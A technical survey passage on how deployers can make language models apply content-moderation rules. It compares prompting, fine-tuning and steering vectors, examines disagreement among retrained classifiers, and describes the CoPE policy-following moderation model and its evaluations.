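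Ostermann and colleagues class fine-tuning as hard to reverse. A deployer that has kept the original weights can go back to them, but it can't easily remove one correction from a model fine-tuned on ten at once. It could train a separate adapter for each correction, but Ostermann and colleagues report that adapters are difficult to combine cleanly. Prompts are easy to combine and undo, but Ostermann and colleagues rate the reliability of prompting as mixed, because small changes in phrasing or in the order of examples can change the output.

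### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared all of these interventions on one task. The model receives an ordinary instruction and has to work a given concept into its response. For example, if asked to write a poem when the concept is baseball, it should bring baseball into the poem. The study used 500 concepts and two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters. For the prompting method, another model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. The trained methods learned from 72 example responses per concept.

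GPT-4o-mini also judged the results. It gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. A fluent poem without baseball therefore scores 0, and so does a page that only repeats the word "baseball". Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. The table shows the average scores on the part of the benchmark built around layer 20 of each model.

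| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.714 | not run |
| Low-rank adapter | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Steering vector from a difference of averages | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting scored highest on both models, but its score on the smaller one was only 0.731, which is what a model would get with full marks on 37% of its responses and zero on the rest. The gap between prompting and full fine-tuning is too small to rank them, especially as Wu and colleagues ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts.

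Moving to the larger model raised prompting's score by almost half but did not improve the adapters' scores. Prompting relies on the model's general ability to follow instructions, which tends to improve with size. *Steering LLMs?* calls the comparison arguably unfair because developers train these models to respond to prompts. That is a fair objection to AxBench as a test of interpretability methods, but a deployer can take advantage of that training.

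The autoencoders came last even though the 500 concepts were descriptions of autoencoder features. The descriptions were part of the problem. *Steering LLMs?* instead matched features to topic tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a strength for each feature separately. With some sets of tags, the autoencoders scored about as well as AxBench's low-rank adapters, though still below prompting. The judge was also sometimes unreliable: it gave some responses a concept score of 0 when they were plainly about the concept.

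### From a broad trait to an exact word

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested whether control over a model depends on how specific the target concept is, from a broad personality trait to a single phrase. Their benchmark, SteerEval, has 72 concepts from three domains (personality, sentiment and language features), divided equally among three levels of detail. Level 1 specifies what to express, level 2 how to express it, and level 3 the exact wording.

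One item from the personality domain concerns autonomy. At level 1, the response should express autonomy in any way. At level 2, it should do so through self-directed choice, with the speaker making decisions instead of deferring to others. At level 3, it must contain the word "self-authored". Checking level 1 takes judgement, but a word search is enough to check level 3.

Xu and colleagues tested prompts with and without three worked examples, and three kinds of steering vector, but did not fine-tune any weights. GPT-4.1-mini rated the same three qualities as in AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4. The scores below are harmonic means, averaged over the three domains and three models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B).

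| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Steering along the main direction of variation (PCA) | 1.68 | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Steering by a difference of averages | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Steering with a trained vector (RePS) | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For broad traits, the better steering vectors did about as well as a prompt without examples and could express the trait more strongly. On the personality items for Gemma, the difference-of-averages vector scored higher than the prompt for expressing the concept (3.16 against 2.57) but lower for following the instruction (3.28 against 3.83).

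At level 3, the two kinds of untrained vector did barely better than no intervention. The responses stayed fluent and relevant, and the strengths used were mostly the lowest selected for these vectors anywhere in the comparison. Apparently no strength produced the required wording without an unacceptable loss of fluency or relevance. The trained vector sometimes succeeded, but its score was less than half the prompt's.

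The level 3 scores are probably the most trustworthy. People rated 432 of the responses for the concept, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.96 for level 3 and 0.81 for level 1.

### Steering methods that beat prompting

Several results from 2026 change the ranking. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, examined what a prompt does to a model's activations. They ran the same response through the model with and without the prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They therefore trained a vector v whose strength depends on the activations h at each token:

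h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

Training determines w, b and v. The best version did this at every layer and learned to reproduce the prompt's effect on the activations. It scored 0.871 on AxBench with Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 with Gemma-2-9B, ahead of prompting on both models. However, its answers on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

Fine-tuning has also improved. Heyman and Vandeputte list a newer way of training low-rank adapters that scores 0.793 on the smaller model, above prompting, but only 0.631 on the larger one. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for adapters on the smaller model, but that test used shorter responses and different instructions, so the scores are not directly comparable.

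Prompting did better against steering when the instructions were exact. Heyman and Vandeputte tested 12 types of formatting instruction on four models and checked the results with a script. On two of the models, the best steering method beat prompting, by 2 and 7 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of the instructions with prompting and 71.9% with the best steering method. Five of the 12 types contain a detail that varies, such as the number of sections to write, and a single vector for "write in sections" cannot represent the number. Without those types, the all-layer method beat prompting on three of the four models.

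Moderation policies contain many such details. If the forum allowed each member two advertisements a week, a prompt could state that limit, and the deployer could later change it to three. A steering vector trained on the old limit would need to be replaced.

A deployer with access to the activations can also combine prompting with steering. Using a trained single-layer steering vector alongside the prompt raised accuracy on all four models, from 62–86% to 83–93%, but lowered the coherence of the text by up to 6 points out of 100.

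The ranking also depends on the behaviour. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. Prompting was still ahead on AxBench, but their steering method beat it on personality with all three models. For truthful and informative answers, Gemma-2-9B scored 92.2 out of 100 with steering and 71.9 with prompting, which was worse than the 79.5 it scored with no intervention. The prompt was one short instruction, while Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering separately for each concept, so a more careful prompt might have narrowed the gap.

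Their method takes a steering vector and removes the directions along which other concepts also vary. They tested vectors built from examples that were about 90% from one group of topics. An ordinary vector's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 because it had picked up the topic along with the concept. The filtered vector kept 88% of its score. Someone deploying a moderation model could easily create the same problem by collecting examples of illegal sales that nearly all involve inhalers.

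### From concepts in text to decisions under a rule

None of these tests involved applying a written policy to posts, so any conclusion about moderation is an inference. The largest difference is that the benchmarks reward an intervention for affecting every response, while a moderation model has to tell posts apart. A steering vector that pushed the model towards "violates" on every post would act much like a lower threshold for flagging posts, but both benchmarks would score it as a success if the concept were "violates". *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench checks only instruction following and fluency, so the vector's other side effects would go unnoticed too.

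In other ways, the benchmarks may underrate steering and fine-tuning. Steering vectors often lose points because they make the text less fluent or relevant, which matters little when the output is a single word. Fine-tuning had only 72 examples per concept, while a large platform may have many thousands of labelled posts.

Prompting probably works better on larger models. All the models here have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest current models follow instructions far better. Prompting's score rose from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, which is consistent with this, but two models from one family are weak evidence.

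The scores also don't measure whether behaviour stays consistent when a prompt is reworded. Heyman and Vandeputte compared several differently worded prompts asking Llama-3.2-3B for sycophancy. From layer 10 onwards, the activations differed more between these equivalent prompts than between a prompt and the steering method trained to imitate it. This doesn't show that the outputs differed meaningfully.

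A prompt is still the sensible first choice for most deployers. It needs the least access to the model, is the easiest to revise, and did well on the level 3 items and formatting instructions, the parts of these tests most like a written rule. The deployer can then run it on labelled posts and use the errors to decide whether fine-tuning is worthwhile.

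## Equally accurate fine-tuned models that disagree on the same posts

Suppose the forum's engineer runs the same fine-tuning program twice on the same labelled posts. The two runs will usually produce different models, because training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights of the newly added output layer and the order of the training examples. If both models get 900 of 1,000 test posts right, accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, but they may make opposite decisions on many posts. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

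When the only possible answers are "violates" and "allowed", two models disagree on exactly those posts that one gets right and the other gets wrong:

disagreements = errors of A + errors of B − 2 × shared errors

Each model here makes 100 errors. If they make the same 100, they never disagree. If they share none, they disagree on 200 posts, a fifth of the test set. If their errors are independent, they share about 10 and disagree on about 180. Accuracy does not show which case applies, so a deployer has to measure the disagreement. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of models that predict reoffending, concludes that the problem may be far milder than the worst case, depending on how much the models' predictions overlap.

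### Retraining a toxicity classifier 40 times

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured this disagreement among toxic-text classifiers. They compared eight popular classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The most accurate was a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit hate speech. They repeated its fine-tuning 40 times, changing only the seed, and kept the 35 versions whose performance was statistically close to the original's. They did the same with the second most accurate classifier, a RoBERTa model trained on the Jigsaw dataset, and kept 16 of 20 versions.

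The main measure, arbitrariness, is the share of sentences on which at least two versions disagree. Pairwise disagreement is how often two versions picked at random disagree. The table gives both measures for the 35 ToxiGen versions, alongside the accuracy of the original classifier.

| Test set | Accuracy of the original | Arbitrariness | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 83.4% | 28.6% | 6.8% |
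| DynaHate | 58.1% | 34.1% | 8.4% |
| Social Bias Frames | 64.1% | 34.4% | 8.7% |
| HateXplain | 67.8% | 31.9% | 8.4% |

Over all four sets, arbitrariness was 34.2% and pairwise disagreement was 8.3%. For the Jigsaw versions, the figures were 23.9% and 6.9%. Arbitrariness tends to rise with the number of versions compared, because a sentence counts as arbitrary if even one version disagrees with the rest. On an average contested sentence, about 5 of the 35 ToxiGen versions (14%) disagreed with the rest. Pairwise disagreement is more useful to a deployer that replaces one version with another. A rate of 8.3% means that about one decision in twelve would change.

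The accuracy column also suggests that comparing retrained versions would miss most of their errors, because the versions share them. If the retrained versions were about as accurate as the original, two of them would both be wrong on roughly 38% of the DynaHate sentences and disagree on only 8%. These test sets are deliberately hard, so both errors and disagreements should be rarer on an ordinary forum, where most posts are plainly harmless.

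Retraining noise also makes corrections harder to judge. If the forum's engineer adds two hundred inhaler questions to the training set, retrains, and finds that 5% of other decisions have changed, a different seed alone may have caused the changes. The engineer can check by retraining a few times with different seeds and without the new examples, then counting how many decisions change.

The models disagreed more on some topics than on others. About 35% of sentences attacking LGBTQ people received conflicting decisions from the ToxiGen versions, compared with about 30% of sentences attacking women or men. Among the Jigsaw versions, the rate for racist speech was more than twice that for sexist speech. These groups are the targets of the sentences, not the writers, so the figures mainly concern unequal protection from abuse. Gomez and colleagues add that a group may also have its own speech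 removed when a classifier misreads its dialect.

The random seed can affect fairness even when it barely affects accuracy. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), changing the seed of one large model on HateXplain moved its balanced accuracy between 0.79 and 0.80, but a measure of unequal treatment for posts about religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A deployer that trains once and checks only accuracy could get a model at either end of that range.

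### The human-rights argument

Gomez and colleagues argue that such decisions violate human rights under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties. Article 19 requires any restriction on expression to be provided by law and necessary for a legitimate aim, so a restriction must follow from a rule. If a post comes down under seed 1 but would have stayed up under seed 42, no rule accounts for the difference. They compare the classifier to a judge who flips a coin, which would breach fair procedure even if the verdict were right. Unequal rates across groups also breach the articles on non-discrimination. Users cannot challenge the arbitrariness, because nobody can detect it by examining only the deployed model.

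They acknowledge that the covenant binds states and reaches companies only indirectly, through national laws and international guidelines. They want companies to measure and disclose arbitrary decisions and to use more human review for the kinds of content most affected, but they don't reject automated moderation.

The coin comparison overstates the effect, since a contested sentence split the versions about 30 to 5 on average. Gomez and colleagues reply that the randomness is itself the violation, whatever its size. But by that standard, assigning each post to whichever moderator is free would also be a violation, because the outcome would depend partly on chance. Gomez and colleagues see human judges as different because judges can disagree for reasons, such as different readings of the law, that others can examine and dispute.

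It also matters how many services use the same model. If one forum wrongly removes a user's post, the user can go to another, unless every other forum runs the same classifier. In that case, agreement between services would make the harm to the user worse.

### Different systems on the same sentences

Products from different companies disagree more. A test sentence in *Safety-Flag* (2026) states that public schools should not admit disabled children. Two general-purpose models, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B did not, perhaps because it contains no slur.

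In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. The systems were moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, one of 55 hostile phrases and, in most cases, a call to act, so the researchers could change only the group.

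On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. Sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.94 on Mistral's service and 0.42 on OpenAI's. For "Christians" the range was 0.97 to 0.59. The systems agreed much more closely on sentences with the most severe slurs.

The systems also differed on positive sentences. Mistral's service scored positive statements about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.02. Claude scored positive sentences containing a racial slur for Black people between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14.

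Different products score text on different scales, so a gap between two average scores doesn't necessarily mean that the products make opposite decisions. They also flag text at different thresholds, which Fasching and Lelkes inferred to be about 0.40 for OpenAI's service and about 0.63 for Mistral's. For the general models, the threshold varied with the group that a sentence mentioned.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in policy. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general models no definition of hate speech, so each applied its own. For example, whether an attack on "woke people" counts depends on whether the rules protect political groups, and platforms differ on this. A deployer may narrow the gap by stating its rule in the prompt, but that would not narrow a gap caused by the seed.

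The systems they tested are now old, and Google has deprecated Perspective, as *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) notes. Newer moderation models still disagree. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge reached 0.60 with each other but only 0.30 and 0.34 with Llama Guard. Developers trained these models on different lists of harms, which may explain part of the disagreement.

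### Predicting disagreement from one model

Retraining a large model dozens of times to find the unstable posts is expensive. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, propose a measure that needs only one fine-tuned model. It makes small random changes to the embedding, the list of numbers that represents an input inside the model, and records how the model's confidence responds:

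S(x) = (1/k) Σ f(xᵢ) − (1/k) Σ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|

Here f(x) is the probability the model assigns to its predicted answer for input x, and x₁ to xₖ are k random points close to x. The first term is the average confidence at these points, and the second subtracts a penalty for variation in that confidence.

Suppose the model is 90% confident about two posts. Three points sampled near the first post give confidences of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.92. Their average is 0.90 and the penalty is about 0.01, so S is 0.89. Three points sampled near the second give 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90. Their average is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.18, so S is 0.57. Despite the model's equal confidence in both, a retrained version is more likely to change its decision on the second post.

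Hamman and colleagues also prove a guarantee:

P( f̄(x) ≥ S(x) − ε ) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε²/32)

The guarantee assumes that retrained versions scatter evenly around a common target, which gives the same answer a probability of f̄(x). Under this assumption, f̄(x) is unlikely to fall more than a margin ε below S(x). This holds only when ε exceeds a minimum, which is small if the versions behave alike near x. A high score is therefore evidence that the decision will survive retraining, but a low score doesn't guarantee that the decision will survive or that it will change.

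The guarantee is very weak in the experiments by Hamman and colleagues, which sampled 30 points per input. With a score of 0.9 and a margin of 0.3, the formula guarantees only an 8% chance that the target probability is at least 0.6. Raising that to 95% would take more than 1,000 points per input. The true chance may be much higher, but the evidence for the measure has to come from its test results.

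The researchers used six datasets of table rows, such as loan applicants and patients, turned each row into sentences for a language model, and fine-tuned 40 versions with different seeds. With 128 training examples, the rank correlation between S and pairwise disagreement was 0.84 or higher on five datasets and 0.54 on German loan data. The correlation between the model's confidence alone and disagreement ranged from 0.26 to 0.93. On one dataset, computing S took 24 minutes including training, while training and running 100 versions took more than nine hours.

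None of the six datasets contained posts. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) tested the measure on ordinary text with fine-tuned BERT-type models in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. The measure tracked disagreement moderately well on paraphrase recognition and much less well on film reviews. Banerjee and colleagues explain that the score follows confidence in one class, so a stable "negative" decision can look unstable. This criticism applies less to Hamman and colleagues' own tests, which scored the class the model predicted.

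Banerjee and colleagues instead average the predictions of several retrained models, take the distance of that average from 0.5, and subtract the variation nearby. Their score matched actual disagreement better, especially with five or more models. They conclude that one model is not enough, but using several loses much of the saving in computation that made the original measure attractive.

### Human disagreement and unclear rules

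Human moderators also disagree with each other. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities. About one in seven was part of a disputed case, in which at least two moderators, human or bot, had taken opposite actions. Nearly half of the disputed actions were in cases that involved a bot, typically because a person had restored a comment the bot had removed. Disputes among people alone accounted for about 7% of all actions.

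That is close to the 8% pairwise disagreement in Gomez and colleagues' study, but the two figures are not comparable. Moderators often never see each other's decisions, so the Reddit logs miss many potential disputes, but most of the communities were political or controversial, which probably raises the rate. When one moderator reversed another, the second had on average 51 days' more experience, so some of these disputes were a form of review, unlike disagreements between models that differ only in their random seed.

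Gomez and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between versions of their classifiers only reflected disagreement between human annotators. The versions did disagree more on sentences that had divided the annotators, but they also disagreed on sentences that every annotator had labelled the same way, which human disagreement can't explain.

Where people do disagree, the rule may be at fault. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, whose annotators labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that decided their choice. On posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive, 73% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels had highlighted substantially the same words. They had noticed the same evidence but disagreed about whether it made the post hateful or only offensive. Three ways of training on these labels all failed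 to make a model accurate on such posts.

The deployer has to decide where that line should be, put it in the policy and relabel the affected examples. More training runs would not settle the question. The developers of CoPE, a moderation model trained on contradictory policies, write policies so that different readers reach the same decision. Writing such policies takes expert time, and a rule precise enough for everyone to apply the same way may give worse results in unusual cases.

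### What it costs to reduce disagreement

The easiest remedy is to keep using one model. This keeps the weights fixed, though repeated runs can still differ, a problem that also arises in Meta's work on reinforcement learning for moderation. But it only preserves the behaviour that the first seed happened to produce, and it works only until a policy change forces the deployer to retrain.

Higher accuracy also reduces disagreement between models. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical-image classifiers for *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They cite a finding that, in well-calibrated groups of models, the rate of disagreement roughly equals the error rate. A larger network raised accuracy on eye scans from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all versions agreed rose by about 10 percentage points. On X-rays, the larger network was no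 more accurate, and agreement hardly changed. A deployer who paid for a larger model would therefore gain consistency only if the model was also more accurate.

Averaging the outputs of several fine-tuned models, together called an ensemble, reduces the influence of any one seed. The computation required is roughly proportional to the number of models, because each must process every post. An ensemble can also abstain when its members lack a clear majority. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021), ensembles of 20 models abstained on 1.4–3.6% of cases in six datasets and 16.5% in a seventh. Ensembles of five abstained on every case, because five votes, even if unanimous, were too few to pass the statistical test.

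People must then decide the cases that the ensemble declines. Banerjee and colleagues measured this trade-off on the paraphrase task by sending pairs with low consistency scores to people. About 40% of wrong decisions escaped review with a single model, about 25% with three models, and about 15% with all 100. Most of the improvement came with the first ten models. But the full ensemble was wrong on about 17% of the pairs before any review, and the researchers allowed the share sent to people to exceed the error rate by up to 15 percentage points. Nearly a third of all decisions could therefore have gone to a person, and no large platform could afford to pay for that much review.

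Human review is practical when only a small share of posts needs it. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), two researchers checked 1,874 conversations, about 1.5% of the total, and changed 169 labels. This took roughly 16 hours, or about half a minute per conversation. Reviewing the same share at the same speed would take about 130 hours a day for a service with a million daily posts.

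A deployer can also look for posts likely to divide people. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave one language model five different instructions, such as to focus on harm or on free expression, and compared the five decisions and the reasons behind them. This comparison had an AUROC of 0.72 for identifying the posts on which human annotators disagreed most, compared with 0.66 from counting the decisions alone. The method requires five generated answers per post. Sending these posts to a single reviewer may not make the outcome any less arbitrary, because another reviewer might well decide differently, so they need a panel or a clearer rule.

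*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) adds that sending uncertain posts to human reviewers is fair only if the model's confidence is equally reliable for every group. If a model is confidently wrong about posts in one dialect, those posts will rarely reach a reviewer.

All of these filters miss errors that every version of the model makes. If the forum's training posts never distinguish buyers from sellers, all 35 retrained models might flag the inhaler question with high confidence. The ensemble would be unanimous, the stability score would be high, and no person would review the post unless its author appealed.

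## CoPE, a model trained on contradictory policies

The forum's deployer could correct the mistake about buyers and sellers by adding labelled posts that distinguish the two. But those labels would reflect only one policy, and some would become wrong once the rule changed.

CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator) is a small moderation model whose developers tried to avoid this by training it on many policies at once. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, contradictory example training, which gives the same post opposite labels under different policies so that no fixed idea of harmful content can fit the training data.

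### One post with several correct labels

Three invented training examples show the idea. Each has a policy, a post and a label, and the post is the same in all three.

| Policy | Post | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Do not offer prescription medicines for sale. | "Does anybody know who still sells inhalers near the station?" | Allowed |
| Do not offer prescription medicines or ask where to get them. | "Does anybody know who still sells inhalers near the station?" | Violates |
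| Do not offer or ask for painkillers or sleeping pills. Posts about other medicines are fine. | "Does anybody know who still sells inhalers near the station?" | Allowed |

A model that ignores the policy has to give all three examples the same answer, so it gets at most two right. Its average training loss is lowest, at about 0.64, when it gives "violates" a probability of one third each time. A model that uses the policy text can bring the loss close to zero, so training adjusts the weights to make the model use the policy.

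The third policy blocks a cruder shortcut that a model might learn, which is to flag more posts under policies that sound strict. It bans requests, as the second policy does, but allows the post because inhalers are not on the list.

Chakrabarti and colleagues say the training policies must be clear and contradict each other, but don't have to be wise. In one of their examples, a hate speech policy that bans even microaggressions against many groups is paired with another that bans only violent threats against a few. They expect a model trained on both extremes to apply any policy in between. The training data can't guarantee that the model will generalise this way. They only ensure that it does badly in training if it ignores the policy altogether.

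### Binocular labelling

The method fails if the labels don't follow from the policies. Under a rule such as "no offensive content about protected groups", annotators would fall back on their own sense of what is offensive, and a model could succeed by doing the same. The developers therefore needed very clear policies and reliable labels, but they didn't want to check every label by hand. They used a procedure called binocular labelling, in which they compared two wordings of the same policy to find unclear passages.

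The team first wrote a seed policy by hand. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, then changed the wording as much as it could while keeping the meaning, and a person tidied up the result. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, labelled a collection of posts under the reworded version and then under the seed policy. The team reviewed only the posts whose two labels differed, and kept the label more faithful to the seed policy. They used what they learned to clarify the seed policy, made a new reworded version from it, and repeated the process.

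The forum's original policy might use the phrase "offer for sale", and the reworded version "advertise for purchase". Suppose a member writes, "Will swap a spare inhaler for a bag of coffee beans." If SafetyKit flags the post under only one wording, the policy is unclear about whether a swap counts as a sale. The deployer can then decide whether it does and add the answer to the rule.

The process stopped when the two sets of labels agreed at an F1 above 0.9. F1 works as a measure of agreement if one set of labels stands in for the correct answers:

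F1 = 2 × flagged under both ÷ (2 × flagged under both + flagged under one only)

Suppose SafetyKit labels 1,000 posts and flags 180 under both wordings, 12 under the original only and 20 under the twin only. F1 is 360 ÷ 392, or about 0.92, so the policy passes. In that round, the team has read the 32 posts whose labels differ instead of all 1,000.

Nobody reviews the other 968. If GPT-4 misreads both wordings in the same way, the mistake enters the training data as a correct label.

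Chakrabarti and colleagues also describe the 0.9 standard as agreement among people, but the procedure measures how consistent one tool's results are with each other. A language model might interpret a phrase like "targeted insult" the same way every time, even when two human moderators disagree about what it means.

### From one policy to twenty-five

The team wrote seed policies of moderate strictness in seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. They defined toxicity narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. Each policy defines the harm, lists what breaks the rule and what doesn't, and gives borderline examples.

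They then wrote four more versions of each policy, from very permissive to very strict, by adding or removing prohibited categories and exceptions. They put these versions through binocular labelling too, but this time they kept the reworded copy as the final text. The five versions therefore differ in phrasing as well as strictness.

In some areas, the team also made three to five small changes to the definitions in each version, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. This produced 15 to 25 policies per area, and the team relabelled the same posts under each one. In the areas that have them, these small changes are probably the best protection against a model that judges only how strict a policy is, because two nearly identical texts require different decisions on a few posts.

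The developers used an ordinary fine-tuning method, training a low-rank adapter on Google's Gemma 2 9B. The model takes a policy and a post and outputs a single token, 1 if the post meets the policy's criteria for a violation and 0 if it doesn't. A decision takes less than a fifth of a second on an A100, a common data-centre processor.

CoPE outputs only one token, so it gives no reason for its decision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, by contrast, reasons about the policy before deciding. CoPE's developers hope to add explanations later.

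### Results against GPT-4o

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE on posts and policy versions held out from training. They compared it with GPT-4o, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI; Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model; and ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model with fixed categories. ShieldGemma, like CoPE, is built on Gemma 2. The table gives F1 scores.

| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | ShieldGemma |
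|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| Hate speech (Ethos, an outside dataset) | 84% | 84% | 74% | 82% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% | 49% | not reported |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 64% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 70% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 50% | 52% |

CoPE matched or beat GPT-4o on every test set, though its developers estimate that it is about 1% of the size. The largest gap, on harassment, is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o's threshold for flagging was evidently much higher than the one used to label the test set. All of GPT-4o's flags were correct (100% precision), but it missed five out of six violations (17% recall). A prompt telling it to flag borderline cases might have closed much of the gap. CoPE's precision on harassment was 69%, and would be lower on a forum where harassment is rarer than in the test set.

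Ethos is the only test set in the table that did not come from the developers' pipeline, and CoPE only tied with GPT-4o on it. Llama Guard 3, which the developers treated as a fixed-category model, scored 83%. Ethos is therefore a weak test of steerability, presumably because its definition of hate speech is close to the usual one.

The other sets favour CoPE, though it is hard to say by how much. The test policies were new to it, but they were variants of policies it had trained on, written by the same people in the same format, and SafetyKit had produced most of the labels. CoPE had learned from a large collection of decisions made this way, while GPT-4o had only the policy text. The paper reports no scores for violent threats or drug sales, although both were among the seven areas.

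The evaluation also lacks a version of Gemma trained on the same posts with only one policy per area, so it is unclear how much of CoPE's advantage comes from the contradictory policies and how much from ordinary fine-tuning. The developers did not report how often versions trained with different random seeds disagree.

F1 is an indirect measure of steerability because many posts get the same label under the strictest and the loosest policy, and a model can classify those correctly without the policy. A direct test would use only posts whose correct label changes from one policy to another, and count how often the model's decision changes with it. Chakrabarti and colleagues acknowledge that no well-defined measure of steerability existed when they wrote.

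Chakrabarti and Willner also have a commercial interest in the result, because they co-founded Zentropi, which offers CoPE as a service. They have released the model's weights, so others can test it. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) describes using the company's system to build a detector for requests to undress or sexualise real people in images. The detector took about an hour to build and performed well on examples from X. Willner had not tried it on a second dataset and expected somewhat lower accuracy there, but argued that an operator could fix any gaps by revising the policy.

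### Newer baselines and a relabelled test

GPT-4o is now an old model. Zentropi's model card *CoPE-B-A4B*, last updated in May 2026, compares CoPE with newer models and introduces a successor built on Google's Gemma 4. Zentropi had relabelled its test set by then, so the scores are not comparable with those in the paper. The original CoPE's F1 on hate speech was 81% in the new test, ten points lower than in the paper.

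CoPE no longer leads on harassment, where it scored 71% to GPT-5.4's 74%. On hate speech GPT-5.4 was well ahead, with 91%. Averaged over all seven areas, though, the original CoPE still scored 80% to GPT-5.4's 78%. That is a good result for a model that can run on one graphics card, if it holds up on other people's data.

The card also lets readers compare a CoPE model with the general-purpose model its developers made it from, a comparison missing from the paper.

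| Area (F1) | Gemma 4 before fine-tuning | CoPE-B-A4B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 65% | 80% | 58% |
| Violence | 63% | 75% | 66% |
| Self-harm | 84% | 93% | 93% |
| Harassment | 65% | 72% | 74% |
| Hate speech | 86% | 87% | 91% |
| Drug sales | 81% | 76% | 76% |
| Sexual content | 87% | 81% | 88% |
| Average | 76% | 81% | 78% |

Fine-tuning helped in five areas and apparently hurt in two, including drug sales, the area closest to the forum's rule. But the drug test probably contains only about 30 violations, since all its recall figures are multiples of one thirtieth. If so, the drop from 81% to 76% comes from just two more missed violations and one more false alarm.

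The toxicity result is the best evidence in the card for contradictory training. GPT-5.4 caught every violation of the narrow toxicity policy, but only 41% of its flags were correct. It seems to have applied a broader definition of toxicity than the policy's, which is the kind of mistake contradictory training was designed to prevent. CoPE-B-A4B caught 85% of violations, and 76% of its flags were correct. However, CoPE had presumably been trained on several versions of this unusual definition, so it may have learned the definition itself rather than how to follow policy text in general.

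Upgrading the model can undo some of a deployer's work. On sexual content, F1 fell from 95% with the original CoPE to 81% with CoPE-B-A4B. Zentropi suggests fixing this with a policy better matched to the deployer's own labelled examples. It also advises customers to reset their thresholds, because the new model is more confident on average, and to revise policies they had tuned for the old one. Adjusting a policy until one model gets the right answers partly fits it to that model, so the policy may need rewriting for the next model even if the rules haven't changed.

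### Policies that people apply alike

The need for such clear policies limits which rules CoPE can apply. Chakrabarti and colleagues excluded rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, and they concede that highly subjective categories may not reach the 0.9 standard. They argue that the restriction may itself be valuable, because platforms must state their criteria instead of assuming that everyone shares them.

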